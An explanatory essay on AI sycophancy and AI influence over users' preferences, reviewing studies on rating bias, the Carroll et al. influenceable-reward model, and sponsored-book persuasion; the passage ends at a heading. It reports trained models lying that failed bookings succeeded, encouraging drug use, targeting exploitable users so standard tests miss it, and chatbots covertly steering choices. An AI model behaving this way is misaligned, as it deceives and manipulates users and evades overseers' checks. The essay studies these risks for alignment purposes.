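The experiments used conversations that researchers had set up. Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They defined three ways a conversation could leave a person less able to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. The rates below are for severe cases and come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

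| Kind of distortion | What the conversation could lead to | Rate of severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user holds false beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user adopts moral judgments that do not fit their own values | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values, or has the AI do so for them | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might distort their beliefs by convincing them that the forest is only scrubland. It might distort their value judgment by pressuring them to rank economic needs above nature when they don't see things that way. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time. That would distort their action while leaving their beliefs and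 values unaffected.

The researchers could usually identify only the potential for these outcomes, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person valued or did afterward. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, the highest share of any topic, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Reality distortion most often came from validating what the user already believed, while outright fabrication was rare. Users often took an active part, asking "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and seldom pushed back against the answer.

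### What ratings and complaints miss

Sharma and colleagues examined user ratings from more than 500,000 interactions between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked at conversations with the potential for distortion and at ones in which the harm seemed to have already happened.

| What the conversation contained | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
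| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made judgments or acted against their own values | Well below average |

A developer that waits for complaints will therefore hear about some harms and miss others. Someone who regrets sending their partner a message written by an AI knows that something went wrong. But someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy against them thinks the AI helped them discover the truth, so they have a reason to rate the conversation highly. Users did not give lower ratings to conversations with signs of adopted false beliefs, and these were also more common. In the December sample, the researchers found them in 0.048% of conversations, compared with 0.018% for signs of distorted action.

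Even the low ratings for regretted actions may exaggerate how well complaints reveal regret. The researchers identified many of these cases because the user had expressed regret in the conversation, and such users were likely to give a thumbs-down. Someone who regrets a message a week later and never tells Claude would not be counted.

The ratings have other limits. They come only from people who chose to give feedback, perhaps because a conversation was unusually good or bad. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user might give a thumbs-up for a well-written letter rather than for the verdict on their marriage that came with it. Unlike these ratings, the experiments by Cheng and colleagues compare how people rate more and less agreeable advice, and they support the same conclusion. Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that users would reliably mark down advice that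 distorts their judgment.

Training may not reward the conversations that users rate highly, because a developer's reward model may have learned from other data as well. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that the user should settle. For each prompt they generated 32 responses and selected the ones that the reward model scored highest. This did not much change the rate of disempowering responses.

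The prompts were artificial, and the AI that graded the responses was sometimes inconsistent. Still, the reward model did not seem to favor such responses the way users apparently did. It also did not keep them from users, although the 32 responses often included better ones.

### Effects over several weeks

People might tire of constant agreement, or discover that it leads to bad decisions. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 people, randomly assigned to an affirming AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters in which they were considering or had done something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

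Participants who talked to the affirming AI found it more helpful, felt better afterward, and were more inclined to act on its advice than participants who talked to other AIs. Over the three weeks, they did not tire of it and felt increasingly understood, even though it remembered nothing between conversations. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would not have revealed a problem here, at least within this period.

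Users of the affirming AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though they did not spend less time with other people. They also became nearly as willing to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family. The researchers think the AI raised the standard for feeling understood. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but the difference was only 0.13 for users of the affirming AI.

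These effects are small, and the affirming AI did not significantly change people's intellectual humility or how well they felt other people understood them. Their emotional well-being was no different from that of the other AI users. It is unclear how the results would apply to ordinary use. The researchers chose topics on which flattery was likely to be harmful, but many real chatbots remember their users, and people may talk to them for years.

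When the same researchers let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best or was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say their choice gave the most useful advice. So some people may knowingly choose comfort over advice rather than mistake one for the other, and a developer that sees only the choice cannot tell which happened.

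Evidence over longer periods is weaker because it comes from people who decided for themselves how much to use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with humans. The study used a statistical correction for the more than 60% who did not return, but it could not assign people to have a companion or not.

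*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a shorter trial, in which Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks. They found no significant effect of the assignment, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness may have led these people to use the chatbot more, rather than the chatbot making them lonelier.

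### The case for validation

A person in distress may need comfort more than correction. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) cites the view in psychotherapy that acknowledging someone's feelings calms them and strengthens their relationship with the therapist. Someone who has just lost a job does not immediately need a list of their mistakes and may be unable to take it in. Meng's letter similarly suggests that making AI less sycophantic could also make it seem less empathetic and less usable. On this view, users may be right to rate supportive advice highly.

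The argument is persuasive about comfort, but comforting people doesn't require agreeing with them. An AI can tell a user that it makes sense to feel hurt by a sister's remark without saying that the sister meant to humiliate them. What the user has written gives the AI reason to believe that the hurt makes sense, but the AI has heard only the user's side of what the sister meant.

In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), Chi, Ganesan and colleagues had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Its replies were more soothing in both roles than with no role. It also agreed more with the user's account of events and offered fewer alternative interpretations as a friend, while as a therapist it agreed less and offered more alternatives.

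Agreement is sometimes appropriate. Chi and colleagues note that it can affirm someone who has been treated unfairly, and a chatbot that answered every report of abuse by raising the abuser's point of view would be cruel. Agreement is more dangerous when the user's premises are false. In simulated conversations, *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that the longer a model accepted a deluded user's premises, the less it did to intervene for the user's safety. With users who were distressed but not deluded, accepting their premises was weakly associated with more intervention. In both groups, however, long runs of emotional validation were associated with less intervention, so comfort may also do harm if it crowds out everything else.

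Ratings may discourage the most extreme flattery. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people responses that ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for moderate validation and fell as the praise became excessive. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared only two kinds of response, and fit Naveed and Fain's finding that a version told to agree almost no matter what did not get higher ratings. But average preferences are not a guide to how much validation a particular person should get, which depends on what they have done and what state they are in.

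People also have trouble telling comfort from agreement. Chi and colleagues asked 94 people without clinical training to look for specific kinds of agreement in the replies, such as siding with the user's moral view of someone else. The participants found only 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The exact figure is uncertain, because the participants were judging replies to strangers and even the trained raters often disagreed about what counted as agreement. The participants rated the friend's replies 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78, too close to give a developer a reason to prefer the therapist's approach.

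## When an AI changes the preferences it is judged by

A user who overlooks a mistake or enjoys flattery is still judging the AI by their own standards. But an AI can also change those standards. A good rating may then show only that the influence worked, because the user is judging the AI by preferences it helped create.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But its developer has trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. The assistant therefore soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt. She sincerely endorses what it did, though she would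 have been horrified at the time she made her original request.

Alice's satisfaction does not show whether the assistant served her well. She would be just as satisfied if the assistant had worn down a concern she was right to have as if she had thought the matter over and decided her diet was too strict.

Developers have the same difficulty when a chatbot's ratings rise over a year. If newcomers rate last year's conversations and this year's equally, the regular users have probably changed, but developers still don't know whether the change is for the better.

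Poverty and other circumstances also shape what people want. An AI is different because its developer may train it on the approval its influence produces, which rewards that influence.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Many people would say the assistant manipulated Alice, meaning that it changed what she wanted by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning. Philosophers disagree about how to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) compares several accounts of the difference and points out that each would lead developers to look for different things.

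One account places manipulation on a continuum between rational persuasion and coercion. The philosopher Robert Noggle objected that some influence lies between the two without being manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, is neither an argument nor a threat, but hardly anyone would call it manipulation. A developer who banned an AI from using any influence between argument and threat would also ban a friendly tone.

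In perhaps the most influential account, Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target does not notice or could not easily notice. This separates it from persuasion and coercion, which are both open. But Klenk asks what has to be hidden. It might be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how someone produced the message. If hiding how the message was produced is enough, any influential text that an AI writes without disclosing its authorship is manipulative.

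Influence can also look manipulative when it is open. In one of Klenk's examples, a digital health assistant checks a user's recent purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of ordering a meal. The user can see what the assistant is trying to do, but the remark gives them no new reason to eat differently and may work only because shame is unpleasant.

Klenk prefers an account of manipulation based on indifference. Roughly, manipulators choose whatever works and do not care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. This fits training on approval fairly well, since the reward depends on whether the user approves, not on whether they have good reasons to. But the account may cover too much, because the same training also reinforces accurate explanations that users like, which nobody would call manipulative. It seems more useful for identifying a risky way to train an AI than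 for telling which of its replies are manipulative.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) avoids needing a definition by limiting how much an AI may change people's preferences at all. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the AI to how they would have developed under some baseline, then caps both the change in any one step and the total over a period. These caps could prevent drastic changes, but the size of a change is a crude guide to whether it is legitimate. A person can give up a conspiracy theory in an afternoon after hearing a good argument, while a slow push toward dependence on a chatbot might stay under both caps.

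### Can people consent to being influenced?

People sometimes want an AI to change them, for example by helping them enjoy exercise, lose interest in gambling or stop caring what a former partner thinks. But many would rather it did not try unless asked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found that attempts to influence users were among the things respondents most disliked, and that respondents often wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". An AI that influences people only when they ask could satisfy both wishes.

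Prior consent can remove the objection that the AI wronged the person by influencing them, but only if it covers what the AI does. Someone who asks an AI fitness coach for motivation has not agreed to be frightened with an invented medical problem. Approval given afterward cannot replace prior consent, because an AI would then have less need to ask permission the better it was at manipulating people.

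Later approval may be poor evidence that the AI acted rightly, even when the user asked for the change. If someone asks an AI to help them feel content in a dull job and it works, they will probably feel content whether or not staying was wise.

It can also be unclear whether someone has withdrawn consent. Alice's original request gave the assistant permission to refuse her later ones. If she has reconsidered on her own and now wants a burger, her new request should probably prevail, perhaps after a reminder of her original one. But if the assistant has spent months weakening her resolve, the developer will find it much harder to defend the assistant's behavior by saying that she changed her mind.

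### When influence pays

Carroll and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out when an AI gains by changing someone's preferences. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an AI takes a series of actions, a single reward function scores each one, and training aims for the highest total. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of functions, *R*_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so the person may score the same action differently before and after the change.

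Their main example is Bob, who starts with no interest in conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI can either show him conspiracy material, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him with his original preferences or returns him to them. Each version of Bob has a view about what the AI should do at every step, including the steps when he is the other version.

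| Bob's preferences | Score for showing the material | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | +10 |
| Changed | +100 | −100 |

Suppose the AI's total is the sum of the scores that Bob would give at the time of each action. The first time it shows him the material, he still has his original preferences, so he gives the action −100. He gives +100 each time after that. Over *H* steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing earns 10*H*. Influence trails 0 to 20 after two steps but leads 100 to 30 after three, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step.

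An AI that maximizes this total over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, against his original wishes. Three steps of influence are worth −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his changed ones, while three steps of inaction are worth +30 and −300 respectively. No course of action is best by both sets, and the scores do not determine which set should count.

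A score of −100 may be too mild for something Bob would hate, but even if the first step scored −1,000, influencing him would give a higher total from the 13th step on. To make influence the worse choice over 100 steps, the original Bob would have to set a penalty of more than 8,900. Carroll and colleagues compare raising the penalty in this way to strategic voting. If the original Bob may raise his penalty to get his way, the changed Bob may raise his reward in response, and there is no natural place for them to stop. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which is open to dispute.

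Carroll and colleagues prove a result for a simplified setting with two sets of preferences, in which the AI can move a person permanently from the first to the second. If the AI can earn a higher average score under the new preferences than it ever could under the old ones, then changing the person's preferences is always the best strategy over a long enough period, because the one-time loss in score from making the change becomes negligible.

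Training the AI to optimize only for short-term results would remove some of these incentives, since slow influence would take effect too late to be rewarded, but it would also leave out long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less. An AI that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer period may avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored longer time horizons for its recommendations.

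### Whose preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for judging the AI, and each fails in at least one of their examples.

| Preferences that count | How to judge the AI | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Score each step by the preferences the person has at that step | The AI converts Bob because later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final | Score every step by the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing, so converting Bob pays even in a single step |
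| Initial | Score every step by the preferences the person started with | The AI locks the person in, or leads them into a life they come to hate |
| Natural | Score each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | The AI gets no credit for helping people improve on those preferences, and harmful influence may still pay |
| Current, without influence | Score each step by current preferences, but require these to develop as they would have without the AI | The rule forbids helpful influence and may allow little except inaction |
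| Immediate | Score only the next step, by current preferences | The AI chooses clickbait and is worse at tasks that need planning |
| Privileged | Score every step by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every version's | Require a result at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have | Inaction may be the only thing allowed |

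Several of these rules roughly match existing practice. A recommender system trained to maximize clicks over time uses something like current preferences, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF can resemble the rule about final preferences, because a rater judges a response after reading it, so the response can get a higher rating by changing the rater's preferences. The privileged set of preferences could be those a person would have with full information, but a developer would still have to decide what those are.

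An AI judged by a person's initial preferences gains nothing by making that person easier to please, but it can have a reason to keep those preferences from changing. It would leave the original Bob alone. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, however, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy material. If he lost interest by chance, it would try to draw him back in, because his recorded preferences favor this. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

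Lock-in could do the most harm where people need to change. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of its user, Charlie, at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages these patterns, although he might otherwise have come to question them. Periodically updating the record of his preferences may not help, because if the chatbot has kept him from changing, he will express the same preferences again.

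Initial preferences can also favor a change that the person will regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will motivate him to become a poet and will keep encouraging him afterward, even though by then he has lost the ambition, hates the life, and would score every further step at −10.

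The last rule in the table tries to avoid all this by allowing influence only if every version of the person would accept the result. Formally, if EU_θ(π) is the total score that the AI's policy π can expect by preferences θ, the rule requires:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ the person could come to have

If several policies pass, the AI may not choose one if another of them would be better for some version of the person and worse for none. In effect, each version gets a veto. The original Bob vetoes any conspiracy material, so the AI does nothing, which seems right. But people could also come to have very unreasonable preferences, and those versions get a veto too. If an AI could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, that potential conspiracy theorist might block it from correcting a false belief the person holds today.

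The rule can still allow methods that many people would object to. In another example, an AI makes a man anxious about dehydration so that he will drink more water. The rule allows a moderate amount of this because every version of him prefers the result to inaction. The rule also depends on knowing what counts as inaction, which is unclear for a news feed because it has to show people something, and whatever it shows may influence them.

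Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no uniquely correct rule. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their examples are deliberately simple and use numbers they chose themselves, so the examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often a real system would fail in these ways.

### Training on simulated users

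In 2024, researchers tested whether training on user feedback could teach a language model to manipulate people. They used a second language model to play the users and rate each conversation from the user's point of view. The simulated users wanted therapy, travel bookings, answers to political questions or advice on whether to try something harmful.

The trained models encouraged drug use and other dangerous behavior, and told users that failed bookings had gone through. When only a small minority of the simulated users would reward such behavior, the models learned to recognize those users from their messages and treated everyone else normally. As a result, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

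The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some cases, but in the booking task it led to a subtler problem. The chatbot tried to persuade users that they did not want to travel, instead of lying about a booking. Users it persuaded would have no reason to complain about not getting a ticket.

The models in these experiments are now very old, and no real person's preferences were involved. The results show that models can learn this kind of influence from training on feedback, but not how often it works on people.

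### Steering people toward sponsored books

AI can influence people's choices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested AI's influence on choices with a shopping task in which 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each chose a book to receive.

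The catalog had about 5,500 books. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the group, the chatbot described all the books neutrally, promoted the sponsored ones, promoted them with a warning and a "Sponsored" label, or promoted them while trying to hide the promotion.

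Participants then said whether they had noticed any bias or steering, and chose between keeping their book and taking $1. Finally, the researchers told them about the sponsorship, including which books were sponsored, and let them make that choice again.

| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Noticed steering | Kept the book over $1 | Change after being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
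| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasive chatbot with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasive chatbot hiding its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | about −5 points |

The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, compared with the search page. The neutral chatbot did not significantly increase that share, so the conversation itself was not the cause. Fewer than one in four people noticed any steering by the persuasive chatbot, though those who did were usually right about which books it had favored.

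The chatbot praised sponsored books and tied them to the reader's tastes, but it also undersold the others by describing them flatly or adding caveats. These two tactics were most strongly associated with people picking a sponsored book, although the researchers did not vary the tactics separately and so cannot be sure that they caused the choices. A reader could easily miss this kind of influence, because they can't tell from a dull description that the chatbot could have written a more appealing one.

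The warning and labels made more people notice the steering, but the drop in sponsored choices, from 61.2% to 55.5%, was not statistically significant. People who had seen the warning had less reason to complain, but the chatbot influenced their choices about as strongly, so those choices were hardly better evidence of which book suited them.

### Does keeping the book show endorsement?

After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, about 32% of the people who had used the persuasive chatbot kept their book, down from 37.6% before, so most of those who had wanted the book still did. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot convinced people rather than merely pressuring them into a choice they would soon abandon.

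This argument has some merit. The participants knew about the influence and could reject its result at no cost, yet they gave up a little money to keep the book. Their choice is better evidence than a thumbs-up from someone who has no idea what the chatbot was doing. It also differs from Bob's approval, because the participants had a chance to discount the influence.

But people had been steered toward one book over another, while the final choice was between keeping their book and taking a dollar. The books cost $7.40 on average, so someone might have liked a different book much more and still reasonably have preferred the one they had to $1. Keeping it shows that they valued it at more than a dollar, but not that they would have chosen it without the steering.

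The debriefing could not fully undo the chatbot's influence either. It identified the sponsored books but did not replace the flat descriptions of the other books with fair ones, so people still had the chatbot's account of what was worth reading. A stronger test would let them choose again from the catalog, with neutral descriptions of every book, and compare their choices with those of people no chatbot had tried to persuade.

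The figures for keeping a book also include everyone who had picked an unsponsored one, who made up nearly 40% of those who used the persuasive chatbot. In every group, most people preferred the dollar to the book even before they learned about the sponsorship, so even if the chatbot changed their preferences, it did not usually make them want the book very much. People who had used a chatbot rated the experience more highly than those who had used search, but they were no more confident that their book was a good fit and no more likely to expect to read it.

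Keeping the book also doesn't show that a reader approved of how the chatbot sold it. A reader may be glad to have discovered a novel and still resent the chatbot for running down the alternatives. Even in the group that had seen a warning and labels from the start, the share who kept their book was about 5 points lower once they knew. Some of those who gave up their book may have thought less of it, while others may have objected to how they came to choose it.

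The experiment was a single session with low stakes, and it may have changed people's beliefs about particular books more than their underlying tastes. Carroll and colleagues' model covers both kinds of change, since either can affect how someone scores an AI. But getting someone to pick a thriller is a much smaller effect than changing what they care about, and the results do not show that a chatbot can do both equally easily.

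### Education and therapy

Teachers and therapists also change the preferences by which people judge them. A student who found history boring may leave a course loving it, and a patient may stop wanting things that once controlled their life. If approval after such a change is worthless as evidence, it seems nobody could learn from a grateful student or recovered patient that the teaching or treatment was good.

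The objection is right that changing someone's preferences is not wrong in itself. Carroll and colleagues agree, noting that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an AI tutor or a therapy chatbot. An AI that had to leave everyone's preferences alone would be little help to Charlie, who needs to reconsider his unhealthy patterns of thought.

The difficulty is telling good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has more energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. These are exactly Bob's numbers. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana but not to convert Bob, yet any rule that looks only at the scores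 has to treat the two cases alike. (Diana's case isn't entirely clear either, since she may have a good reason to rest.)

The pattern of approval therefore cannot distinguish these cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know the mechanism behind a change in preferences before they decide whether an AI should follow it. The AI should take people's later judgments into account if they are better considered, but it may be right to keep to the earlier ones if people have stopped weighing all the information in front of them.

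Good teaching usually gives students the means to challenge the teacher. Someone who learns statistics, for example, can use it to find a mistake in the statistics lecture. Conspiracy theories often give people reasons to distrust anyone who might correct them. An AI is closer to the teacher if it changes someone's mind with evidence they can check and tells them what would count against the new view. If it instead persuades them by making other sources of advice look unappealing, it is closer to the chatbot that undersold the rival books.

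Teachers and therapists can also point to results that do not depend on the new preferences. Before and after treatment, a patient with a fear of flying wants to be able to fly, and anyone can see whether they board the plane. An examiner who did not teach the course can check what the students know. In these cases approval is only part of the evidence, and the person would have accepted much of the rest before the teaching or therapy began.

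If a course teaches people to love opera but does little else for them, their approval is weak evidence that the change was worthwhile. Few people would object to the course, though, since the students signed up for it and can stop going. The stakes are much higher when a school indoctrinates its pupils or a therapist makes a patient dependent. The pupils and the patient may be sincerely grateful, but nobody should accept their gratitude as a defense. Children cannot consent to their schooling in the way adults can, which is one reason to have parents and inspectors look at what a school does and not only at whether its pupils like it.

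The same standard is reasonable for AI. The developer of a tutoring system can have someone else test what students have learned, and the developer of a therapy chatbot can check whether patients are closer to the goals they had when they started. If developers know only that people who have used a system for months approve of it, they cannot tell whether the system has helped those people or just made them easier to please.

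## Preferences adapted to limited options

Limited options can change what people want even when nobody is trying to influence them. Someone who cannot have a thing may stop wanting it and sincerely say they are satisfied without it. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. A user with such a preference may rate an AI highly mainly because they have given up on anything better.

### The fox and the grapes

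In one of Aesop's fables, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants*, Jon Elster (1982) uses the fable to criticize the view that society should choose whatever best satisfies people's preferences. On that view, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

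Elster separates this kind of adaptation from other ways of coping with disappointment. Someone who fails to get a promotion might change their view of the facts by deciding that their bosses fear their talent, which is wishful thinking. They might change what they value by deciding that the top job was never worth having, which is sour grapes. Or they might notice how frustrated they are and set out to enjoy the free time their present job leaves them. Elster calls this last response "character planning" and thinks a person who does it can be fully free.

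Sour grapes and character planning, the deliberate revision of one's aims, can both leave someone content with the same job. With sour grapes, the preference changes "behind my back", as Elster puts it, because wanting what one cannot get is so uncomfortable. The change also tends to go too far, so that people want even less than they could have. It usually works by devaluing what is out of reach, whereas someone engaged in character planning looks for the good in what is available. These are only tendencies, and in most cases one can tell the two apart only by finding out how the preference formed.

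Adaptation can also look like learning. A farm laborer who moves to the city may come to prefer it because he has learned what city life is like, and he will then probably still prefer it after moving back. If he has only resigned himself to wherever he lives, his preference will reverse when he returns to the farm. Elster offers another check. If someone wants to do something and knows they are free not to do it, a lack of alternatives can't be the reason they want it.

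It is harder to say why adaptation should be worse than character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the true explanation of an adaptive preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour only because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour for that reason. Colburn does not object to adaptation simply because it is unconscious, since people do not consciously decide to want food or sleep either. For him, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and people have not really decided for themselves if their reasons depend on a cause they could not recognize.

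### Contentment among deprived people

The economist Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who, unlike the fox in the fable, have never wanted the basic good they lack, because they have always lived without it or have heard all their lives that it is not for people like them. His best-known evidence, which Martha Nussbaum recounts in *Women and Human Development*, comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, even though widows tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition.

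Nussbaum met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government program reached their village, they apparently did not think they were malnourished or that their conditions were unhealthy. Afterward they were much less satisfied and petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. The program would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey, although the women valued the changes and would not have chosen to go back.

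Nussbaum thinks Elster's account condemns too much. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to be basketball stars. Most of them adjust to what they can achieve, much as the fox gave up on the grapes, and are better off for it. Giving up on clean water is different because people have a right to it. So we can't tell which adaptations are bad without some view about what people are entitled to. Nussbaum offers a list of central capabilities, such as being able to have good health and to live with and care about others. She still gives people's desires some weight in justifying the list, because she thinks respecting people includes respecting what they strive for.

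The evidence that deprived people fail to notice their own deprivation is mixed. Sen observed that people report more illness in the United States than in the Indian state of Kerala, and more in Kerala than in Bihar, which has much poorer health services. But *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) found that people in India with no education reported more illness and worse general health than the most educated did, based on large national surveys from 1995 to 2004. If disadvantage regularly kept people from noticing that they were ill, we would expect those with no education to report less illness.

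Poor people might report more illness than rich people and still report less than they have. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared people's self-reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. Adaptation may not be the reason. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who has never seen a doctor may have no way of knowing they have it. The Bengal widows may have known that they were ill but thought it improper to complain to a stranger. A favorable report could reflect low expectations, ignorance or politeness, and the report alone is not enough to tell which.

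### Khader's account

The philosopher Serene Khader drops the requirement that adaptation be unconscious or irrational. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book of the same name, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. It formed under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
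3. There is reason to think the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions.

Khader wrote mainly about poor women in the global South and the organizations that try to help them. She wanted a definition of adaptive preferences that would let these organizations act without treating the women as incapable of deciding for themselves. She argues that people can have adaptive preferences about some things and still want what is good for them in others. A woman might accept less food than her husband and still fight for her daughter's schooling. Khader therefore starts with a vague idea of "flourishing" and has outsiders work out the details with the people whose lives are in question.

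She also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They may treat a choice as a person's real preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. They may overlook a forced trade-off, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she refused him. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

The reviewer finds these warnings illuminating but doubts the definition. If the woman is choosing sensibly among terrible options, the problem seems to be her options rather than her preferences, so it is odd to call the preferences adaptive. Khader also rejects the idea that adaptive preferences lack autonomy, partly on the grounds that it leads to disrespectful policies. The reviewer objects that an idea can have bad effects and still be true.

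### An isolated person and an AI companion

These accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same person. Suppose Ruth, who is 70 and has trouble walking, talks to an AI companion every evening and says she prefers it to human company. The table applies three tests to four versions of her story. Elster's test is about how the preference formed, Khader's is about whether it conflicts with flourishing, and Colburn's is about autonomy.

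| Ruth's situation | Sour grapes (Elster)? | Conflicts with flourishing, under bad conditions (Khader)? | Autonomous (Colburn)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody visits her, and she has come to think that people are dull | Yes | Probably | No |
| Nobody visits her. She knows that this is why she turned to the companion, and she has deliberately learned to enjoy it | No | Probably | Yes |
| She has a close family, but her chess club has shut. She now thinks its members were dull and would rather play the companion | Yes | No | No |
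| She has good friends nearby, knows both kinds of company well and prefers the companion | No | No | Yes |

Khader's answer is only "probably" in the first two versions because it depends on whether a person can flourish without human contact, and on whether Ruth might change her mind if she had it. Someone who thinks a hermit can flourish will doubt that Ruth has lost anything essential. Nussbaum avoids part of this dispute by asking what people are able to do rather than what they do. On her view, a hermit who could have company and declines it is not deprived, but Ruth is, because she doesn't have the choice.

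Elster's and Colburn's tests agree in all four versions, since Colburn set out to explain what Elster thought was wrong with sour grapes. The tests differ if the companion has quietly turned Ruth against friends she could still see. Elster would call that manipulation, because someone else caused the change, while Colburn would say her preference lacks autonomy whatever the cause.

The second version matters most for interpreting ratings. In it, Ruth has knowingly decided how to live, so she has a strong claim that others should respect her choice. But her five-star rating is hardly any better as evidence that the companion is a good substitute for friends than it would be in the first version, because in both she is comparing it with an empty evening. To judge the companion as a substitute, its developer needs to know what she is missing more than whether she is autonomous.

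An outsider could also misread Ruth's preference. She may prefer the companion only to the human company on offer, such as a neighbor who belittles her, and not to friendship in general. She may also be weighing conversation against the pain and expense of traveling to it. In that case, a better bus service might do more than persuasion to change how she spends her evenings.

### In defense of adapted preferences

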